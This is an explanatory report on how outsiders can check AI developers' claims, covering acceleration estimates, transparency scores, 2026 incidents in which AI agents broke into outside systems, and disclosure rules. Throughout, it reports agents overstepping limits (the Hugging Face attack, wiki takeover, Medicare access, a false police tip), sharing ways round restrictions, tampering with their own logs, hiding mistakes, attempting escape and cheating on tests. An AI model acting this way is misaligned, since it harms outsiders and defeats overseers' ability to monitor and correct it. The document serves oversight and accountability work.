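*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

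Anthropic also had a reason to prefer the lower number, because its safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public sentence was defensible as a central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, which readers most needed to judge whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

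A later measurement shows how wide that uncertainty is. After eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4.

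In METR's informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is far higher than a doubling of progress, but the two figures don't have to contradict each other. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take half as long (0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.5). The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, so a claim about employees' output should never be taken as one about the company's progress.

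In reply to METR's assessment, McCandlish said that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the reply in full. This admission has little value as evidence, because METR had described the redactions in its own report.

### Scoring developers on what they disclose

Grading claims one at a time is slow, so researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company out of 100. The index covers 15 areas, including the data and computing power used to build the model, its characteristics, and its use after release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

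IBM came first in the 2025 edition with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Releasing a model's code or internal parameters didn't guarantee a good score, as DeepSeek and Meta showed.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 is partly due to another change in what was measured. In 2025 the researchers added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Adding companies can lower the average on its own. If ten companies kept their score of 58 and three new ones scored 20, the average would drop to 49 without any company becoming more secretive. A fair comparison would use the same companies and the same indicators in both years.

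The index measures what a company discloses, not whether it is true. A developer that published a detailed but false account of its training data could score higher than one that declined to answer. The score is most useful for finding gaps. If a company discloses nothing about how it monitors a model after release, a customer knows to ask about this before signing a contract.

Testing the models directly avoids this limit. The AI safety company Gray Swan has launched a public tracker of how models behave across 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica reports wide differences between them. In 25 scenarios that tempt a model to cheat for a better score, the cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it has also developed new benchmarks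 with Nvidia, whose models are among those it tests. Nvidia's models did badly, which is some evidence against favouritism. The tracker covers models that outsiders can use, so readers can't use it to check a developer's claims about unreleased models or about events inside the company.

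## Testing AI developers' incident reports

Outsiders can test a released model, but they usually depend on its developer to tell them what went wrong during training or testing. In 2026 several developers admitted that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems, or written to other people's websites, without permission. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, often by running programs and using the internet. Agents that reach someone else's system usually leave traces there, so outsiders can check some of these incident reports against evidence the developer doesn't control.

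### Four dates for each incident

To see how long each stage took, a reader needs to know when an incident began, when the developer found out, when it told the people affected or a government, and when the public heard. Knowing who noticed the incident first also helps. All dates are in 2026 unless the table shows otherwise.

| Incident | Began | Developer aware | Those affected or government told | Public | First noticed by |
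|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 8 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: posts on a German wiki | 24 May | Probably 21 June | Unknown | 4 September (researchers), 5 September (OpenAI) | A wiki moderator |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 2 July or earlier | Unknown | After 84 days | 24 September (Australia's prime minister) | Unknown |
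| OpenAI: agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | Unknown | By 26 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: break-ins during tests | April | Second half of July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: visa forms | May and August (year disputed) | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
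| Meta: break-ins | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Months afterwards | Meta |

The next table counts both delays from when the developer itself discovered the incident, because usually only the developer can shut an agent down, although a victim can block it.

| Incident | Detection delay | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 12 days | 1 day |
| German wiki | 28 days | 76 days |
| Agent in training, 20 September | 15 minutes | Up to 6 days |
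| Anthropic's break-ins (earliest) | 11 to 17 weeks | Up to 2 weeks |
| Visa forms (earliest) | 4 to 5 months, or about 13 | 9 to 18 days |
| False tip to police | 72 days | 11 days |

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two days later, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

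The 12-day detection delay depends on which date counts as the start of the incident. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the models had been leaving each other messages since May. Counting from then, OpenAI took about two months to notice that something was wrong. OpenAI conceded in its 37-page report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

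Readers can compare OpenAI's report with the one that Hugging Face, the other company involved, published four weeks earlier. Forlini found Hugging Face's report more technical, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report is almost all text and omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Readers can't make such a comparison when an incident stays within the developer's own systems.

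The dates for the Australian case are less certain. OpenAI's agents got into a website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and reached non-public files. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency that runs the site. Counting back 84 days from the prime minister's announcement on 24 September gives 2 July, so the breach happened then or earlier. If the 84 days started when OpenAI discovered the breach, it waited nearly three months to tell the agency. If they started with the breach itself, OpenAI may not have known about it for much of that time.

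The Hugging Face attack prompted a review in which Anthropic found three break-ins by its Claude models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the announcement to 30 July and traces the misconfigured tests as far back as April.

In the visa case, a Claude model submitted 20 incomplete applications through the US State Department's public website, and the department processed none of them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion article, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026. Whether the oldest applications went unnoticed for a few months or for more than a year depends on which dates are correct.

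Another Claude model came across a website for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a made-up sighting of someone matching a description. The police department's spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it.

Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the false tip, but did not know about the tip for the first 72 days. A strict deadline for reporting known incidents could have shortened this delay by nine days at most. In the wiki case, OpenAI made its public statement after 104 days and had probably known about the incident for the last 76, so a deadline could have removed most of the delay.

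Fast detection doesn't guarantee control either. Tom's Hardware reports that in the training run of 20 September, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it.

Most of the dates for Meta are missing. WGCU's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, a report from the US broadcaster NPR, says Meta found its AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened.

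More searching turns up more incidents, as it did among Arthur Andersen's clients after Enron collapsed. The disclosures since July therefore don't show that agents have suddenly become worse. Anthropic first searched its records of cybersecurity tests for serious cases. It then widened the search to other tests and to milder cases, and reported the visa forms and the false tip. A developer that has reported nothing may have searched less, so incident reports should state which records the developer searched and what it was looking for.

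### The German wiki

DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. From 24 May 2026, AI agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, and about 1,000 more on other sites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were taking a timed test that involved looking things up online, and they used the wiki to share answers and advice on getting round their restrictions. When a moderator noticed in June and began deleting the posts, the agents created backup pages.

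On 21 June, someone using an address on OpenAI's network began browsing the site the way a person would. The editing stopped the next day. The timing suggests that OpenAI staff had found the posts and stopped the agents, but it doesn't show who knew or what they told their managers.

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a reconstruction. Four of them, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They also released their data, which the programmer Simon Willison turned into a searchable public database. In the timeline Willison summarises, the agents had already left test edits on another wiki on 11 May. If the incident began then, it took 41 days to detect instead of 28.

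Many of the agents' names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", pointed to OpenAI, but anyone can choose a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which has many customers. The visits from OpenAI's network were stronger evidence, and OpenAI confirmed its role the day after the researchers published their report.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI's leaders had found out about the wiki incident weeks earlier and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation, which doesn't explain why the leaders stayed silent.

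OpenAI explained that it handled such events in two ways. It treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, followed the usual procedure for one, and told the public a day after finding that its agents were responsible. It regarded the wiki posts as misalignment, meaning model behaviour that the developers did not intend. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," the company wrote. It normally described such behaviour in research papers and system cards, and it considered the wiki posts similar to cases it had already published. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, an independent record of the case, notes that OpenAI also objected to the word "hacking".

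The explanation has some merit. The wiki was open to anyone, and researchers may learn more from a careful description of a type of behaviour than from an announcement each time it happens. But a system card doesn't help a moderator who is deleting thousands of posts without knowing where they come from. OpenAI could also have described every type of misalignment accurately without anyone learning that its agents had taken over someone else's website.

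Hospital staff in the American studies did not consider most harm to patients reportable. OpenAI's categories had a similar effect, because the wiki posts did not count as the kind of event the company announced. To judge whether a developer has reported all its incidents, a reader therefore first needs to know what it counts as an incident.

After the reconstruction came out, volunteers found new sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the number of new sites at 12. Researchers believed these agents were OpenAI's too. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after others made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software.

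### Six, eighty or tens of thousands

By November, three very different figures for AI incidents were in circulation:

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | OpenAI, 16 September | Cases of misalignment in its first set of reports |
| More than 80 | California, which says OpenAI admitted it | Times that OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing |
| Tens of thousands | Unnamed sources who spoke to Axios | Problematic steps by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including failed attempts |

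*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid their mistakes, invented financial data and uploaded files to public websites without asking. The earliest case dates from October 2025, roughly 11 months before the public heard about it. OpenAI chose the six cases itself, and stated that they were not a comprehensive account of known cases and did not show how often misalignment happens.

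Even these six reports don't all count the same thing. One covers 27 occasions when an unreleased model inserted improper instructions into its own notes. Another covers two uploads, one in October and one in January.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. This even broader count includes failed attempts, and some of the incidents come from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

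Large numbers like this can come from low rates. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in an experiment where it couldn't complete the task any other way. At that rate, a developer that ran 300,000 such tests would record about 4,500 attempts. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, though most probably give the model less reason to escape.

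All three kinds of figure can be correct at once. Suppose a developer runs 500,000 tests in a year, and its monitor flags 20,000 in which a model did something it shouldn't. In 19,500 of these, the attempt failed or the test was designed to provoke it. The other 500 belong to 80 episodes, because many agents often take part in the same one. Twenty of the episodes affected someone outside the company, and the company published reports on six of those.

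The developer's reporting rate is then 30% for episodes that affected outsiders (6/20), 7.5% for all episodes (6/80) and 0.03% for flagged tests (6/20,000). Any of these rates could appear in a headline. The wiki case has the same ambiguity, because it can be counted as one incident, more than 3,700 names or about 18,000 posts.

Dividing OpenAI's six reports by California's 80 would not give a reliable reporting rate. The six exclude the Hugging Face attack and the wiki posts, which were already public, and some describe concealed mistakes that California might not count as a loss of control. The two-list estimate would also be unreliable, because OpenAI tends to acknowledge incidents that others have already exposed, which inflates the overlap between the lists.

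The figure of 80 still seems the most useful of the three for judging completeness, because it appears to count episodes and concerns only one company. California says it is higher than both the number OpenAI has disclosed and the number outside researchers have found. If so, the public record is incomplete, although we can't tell how serious the missing cases are.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, used yet another measure, speaking of "dozens" of cases in which agents had accessed information without authorisation, according to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026). Mother Jones reports that OpenAI said its agents' unexpected contacts with US government websites were not breaches, so officials' and developers' counts could differ without either side lying.

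### California's lawsuit

The figure of 80 comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. CNA reports that the lawsuit is the first by a state over the cyberattacks and that it accuses the company of breaking consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance. California wants the court to stop the conduct and order OpenAI to pay damages. In August, a group of 15 states demanded more openness about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

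California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are, had poor security, obstructed the state's investigation and discouraged employees from raising safety concerns. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office sent the company a subpoena in September and says the company has not answered detailed questions. The office argues that the known attacks may be only a small part of the total.

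OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. In the remarks NPR quoted, he neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 80.

These are one side's claims, and no court has tested them yet. The figure deserves more weight than most of the complaint, because California attributes it to OpenAI and the company could easily expose a misquotation. But readers have only an opponent's summary of what OpenAI said. OpenAI may have counted incidents broadly to be cautious with a regulator, or the state may have chosen the phrase "lost control". The company's written answer, with the definition it used and the date of each incident, would largely resolve these questions.

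The lawsuit could produce better evidence than either side's statements, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. But the two sides could also reach a settlement that keeps those records private.

### How outsiders could check for missing incidents

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said disclosure was slower than the company would have liked because staff had to understand petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of activity logs and work with the organisations affected. This is plausible, and it also means a list of incidents is only as complete as the company's search of those logs.

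A developer could let outsiders check its incident list against a random sample of agents' activity records, much as inspectors checked hospitals' reports against patients' records. The developer would have to give them a complete index of test runs and finalise its list before learning which runs they had chosen.

Serious incidents are rare, which makes them hard to find by random sampling. Suppose an agent crosses into someone else's system in one run in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of including such a case. But if only 2% of runs contact anything outside the company, and all the crossings are among them, the rate in that group is one in 200. A random sample of 1,000 runs from that group would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one crossing, and would include about five on average.

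Five cases would be too few to estimate a reporting rate precisely, but they would still be informative. If a developer had reported 90% of its incidents, there would be less than a 1% chance that it had missed three of the five.

Network records could make the check harder to evade. Someone other than the team under review should keep the list of runs that contacted outside systems, because agents may tamper with records of their own activity. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with theirs, according to the investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

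### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* alongside its six reports on 16 September. The framework commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment. In it, OpenAI admits that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. Staff had often waited until they could put several cases into one report.

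According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, during development and testing as well as after release. The threshold is low, because a case can qualify even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a pattern. The wiki posts would clearly qualify.

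Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
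| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, often involving people outside the company | None |

If the wiki posts had gone to a minor investigation on 22 June, OpenAI would have aimed to publish a report by about 9 July, eight weeks before the outside researchers published theirs. But the posts affected someone else's website, so reviewers could have sent them to the track without a deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone to that track.

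The incidents that matter most to outsiders are therefore likely to have the weakest deadline. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for flexibility, since publishing the details of an attack before the victim has fixed the weakness could help other attackers. But OpenAI could still report the event without those details. The framework lets it publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, and OpenAI could make that notice compulsory within, say, six business days, with the technical details to follow.

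The 6- and 12-day targets also depend on when the count starts. If it starts when reviewers choose a track, a case can wait in the queue before then without missing any target. Outsiders could check the targets more easily if every report gave the date an employee first flagged the case.

OpenAI's own staff make all of these decisions. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. But in the wiki case, according to Reuters, the leaders themselves had stayed silent. An appeal to someone outside the company would be a stronger safeguard.

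### What the law requires

OpenAI's framework is voluntary, but governments have begun to set rules of their own:

| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Does the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for a breach and 15 for harm, from awareness | EU AI Office and national authorities | No |
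| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | No, only an anonymised yearly summary |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | The state | Not routinely |
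| White House task force's demand | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Those affected and the authorities | The task force demanded this of Anthropic |

The EU code explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The Next Web points out that the code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025, so OpenAI had some reporting standard to follow, despite implying that it had none. But The Next Web acknowledges that the wiki posts don't fit neatly into any of the code's categories.

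The code's secrecy is also a political problem, because when reports go only to regulators, lawmakers and the public can't tell what the company has admitted. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a much narrower trigger than its name for these events suggests. A critical safety incident has to involve one of the following:

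- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's internal parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such risks by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

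None of the incidents in the timeline is known to have killed or injured anyone, so only the condition about deception could apply. The Hugging Face attack may meet that condition, because the agents tried to hide what they were doing and the test was about hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not the company.

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it covered none of the 2026 incidents. If it had applied, it would probably have covered about the same incidents as SB 53, with a shorter reporting deadline.

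After Anthropic's disclosures in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm, and that the process "is not optional". TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, relaying a report by Axios, notes that the statement specified neither penalties nor a way to enforce it. Companies therefore can't tell what penalty, if any, they would face for hiding an incident.

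More precise definitions followed within days. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes voluntary federal guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance defines a control incident as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator put in place. An incident can count even if no outsiders are harmed, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving.

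The guidance also covers near misses and asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to alter and investigate root causes before restarting a system. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents.

The table below estimates which incidents each set of rules would have covered if every developer had been subject to it at the time. The entries are judgments based on the published descriptions, and lawyers could dispute several of them.

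| Incident | OpenAI's framework | EU code | SB 53 | White House demand | Federal definition of a control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, probably without a deadline | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| German wiki | Yes, perhaps without a deadline | No clear category | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Yes, probably without a deadline | If the breach was serious enough | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
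| Anthropic's break-ins | Yes, probably without a deadline | If the breaches were serious enough | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Visa forms and police tip | Yes | Probably not | No | Yes | Visa forms probably, tip less clearly |
| Meta's break-ins | Probably | Depends on severity | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

The binding rules with clear deadlines would have added little in 2026. The EU code gave OpenAI until 25 July to report the Hugging Face attack to the authorities, but the company had made the attack public by 21 July. The code and SB 53 probably didn't cover the wiki posts, the visa forms or the false tip. The widest definition of an incident is in voluntary guidance.

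All these deadlines also depend on the company noticing the incident. Anthropic could have met them all and still taken 72 days to tell the Philadelphia police. To shorten that delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents and prove that the monitoring works, for example by letting a regulator plant harmful actions to see whether the developer detects them.

Better reporting also creates a legal risk for the company. Hoefer points out that a candid report that details what engineers knew and which safeguards failed is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Other developers will have noticed, and their lawyers may now advise them to disclose less.

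Confidential reporting, as in aviation, would reduce that risk, but AI incidents can stay hidden even when they affect other people. Confidential reporting would therefore suit only near misses that stayed within the developer's systems, where nobody outside needs a warning. If an agent reaches someone else's website or files, the owner needs to know promptly, and the public needs to know which company was responsible.

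## Judging outside assessments of AI developers

Most of the evidence about what AI agents did, and when managers found out, is in the developers' own records. In 2026 some developers began to let embedded assessors examine part of it. These are outside evaluators who work inside a developer, with access to internal systems and staff. They can look into matters that no test of a released model would reveal, such as how an unreleased model behaves in training. But the developer decides whom to let in, which records to show them and, in many cases, what they may publish.

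A favourable assessment means little until the reader knows what terms the assessors worked under. These questions cover the main ones:

1. Who set the scope? Find out which models, dates and questions the assessors had to leave out. Suppose a developer has 20 internal models, five of which share a dangerous fault. Assessors who pick four at random have about a 72% chance of including at least one of the five. If the developer picks, the chance could be zero.
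2. What access did the assessors get? Raw activity logs are better evidence than summaries, and logs that the assessors chose are better than logs that the developer chose.
3. How long did they have, and could they come back? People often discover what they should have asked for only after reading the first batch of records.
4. Who paid? Count free computing power and any other business with the developer, as well as fees.
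5. Who decides what to publish? A developer should have the chance to correct factual errors. If it can also veto conclusions, it has editorial control.
6. What did the developer redact, and may the assessors say so?
7. What could happen to assessors who report bad news, and to employees who help them?

The right to disclose redactions is important because it makes it harder for developers to hide bad news. In Dye's model, managers can hide bad news because outsiders don't know whether there is any news to hide. A blacked-out paragraph removes that doubt, and if the assessors add that the missing evidence affected their conclusions, a sceptical reader can infer that the evidence was probably unfavourable. Readers can't make that inference if the report has to look complete.

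### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe the differences between the levels roughly as follows:

| Level | What the auditor can rely on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | The best existing practice, and their suggested minimum for all frontier AI |
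| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, about risks across the company | Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all the relevant systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that none of its models tried to get round its safeguards last quarter. For AAL-1, an auditor might test one model and read the developer's summary of its monitoring. For AAL-2, the auditor would also read internal records and interview staff. For AAL-3, it would make sense to draw a sample from a complete list of model runs and compare that list with other records, such as the electricity or computing time used. An AAL-4 audit would need evidence that would hold up even if managers were forging records,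 perhaps logs from hardware that the developer cannot alter. (The example is invented, and the real requirements would depend on the system.)

The highest level is so demanding because auditors can collect a lot of evidence and still miss deception. Wirecard's auditors had years of confirmations for money that probably did not exist.

Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the proposal's many authors, and all three organisations now assess OpenAI. They know the work well, but they would gain influence if developers adopted the scheme. No independent body decides which level an audit has reached, so a reader should check any AAL label against the auditor's terms of access.

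### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work in unusual detail, so it is a good case for trying out the checklist.

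OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers answered seven specific questions about what the agents did and why. They did not cover earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. They also did not check OpenAI's report on the attack, which they did not see before publication. Their findings are evidence about how the agents behaved, but do not confirm that OpenAI handled the incident well.

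The researchers were due to spend two days on the premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how staff had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. Their second report noted that the data was still incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back for 15 and 16 August and gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning.

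OpenAI deserves credit for this, since it could have ended the exercise after two days. But the researchers got the fuller data only because they noticed what was missing and asked for it. If they had published after the first visit, the same respected people would have produced a report based on worse evidence. On the third visit, they also learned that "PHASEONE", a word in many of the agents' messages, was the name of an agent that had done much to organise the others. They had assumed it meant a stage of a project.

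Even the final data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. The researchers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than three people could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, who found the agents' analyses "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". More access would not have solved this problem without more time or better tools.

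As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the developer's models, worth an estimated $400,000 in this case, or around $300 per transcript. Without that free use, an assessor would probably have had to read far less.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. OpenAI also removed some figures as trade secrets. However, the two sides agreed on wording to mark the redactions, and the researchers state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This is much better evidence than the same assurance from OpenAI would be.

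The most revealing part of the report is a footnote in which Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

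The admission makes the researchers look less independent, so there is little reason to doubt it. It also confirms that control over access can put pressure on an assessor the developer doesn't pay. Readers can't tell which sentences would have been different without that pressure. It is sensible to rely on the report's facts but assume that its tone and emphasis may be somewhat kinder to OpenAI as a result.

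CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes another exercise, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine the system that monitors its agents. Staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The assessors could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they expected greater transparency in future.

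The assessors found several weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A reader can therefore treat the weaknesses as independently established and the fixes as OpenAI's claim.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access to its systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the phrase he used, "employee-like access". Two months later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

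| Assessor | What it will assess | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects which employees it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | The first phase covers one training run |
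| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's description of the access given to assessors. Depending on what each assessor needs, it can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, versions of a model saved during training, and discussions with the staff responsible. Assessors with this access can learn much more than an outsider can by using ChatGPT, but the details of the access differ considerably between the four firms.

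**Apollo Research.** According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitoring a model's reasoning would detect it. Apollo will publish one report on the first question and another on the other three.

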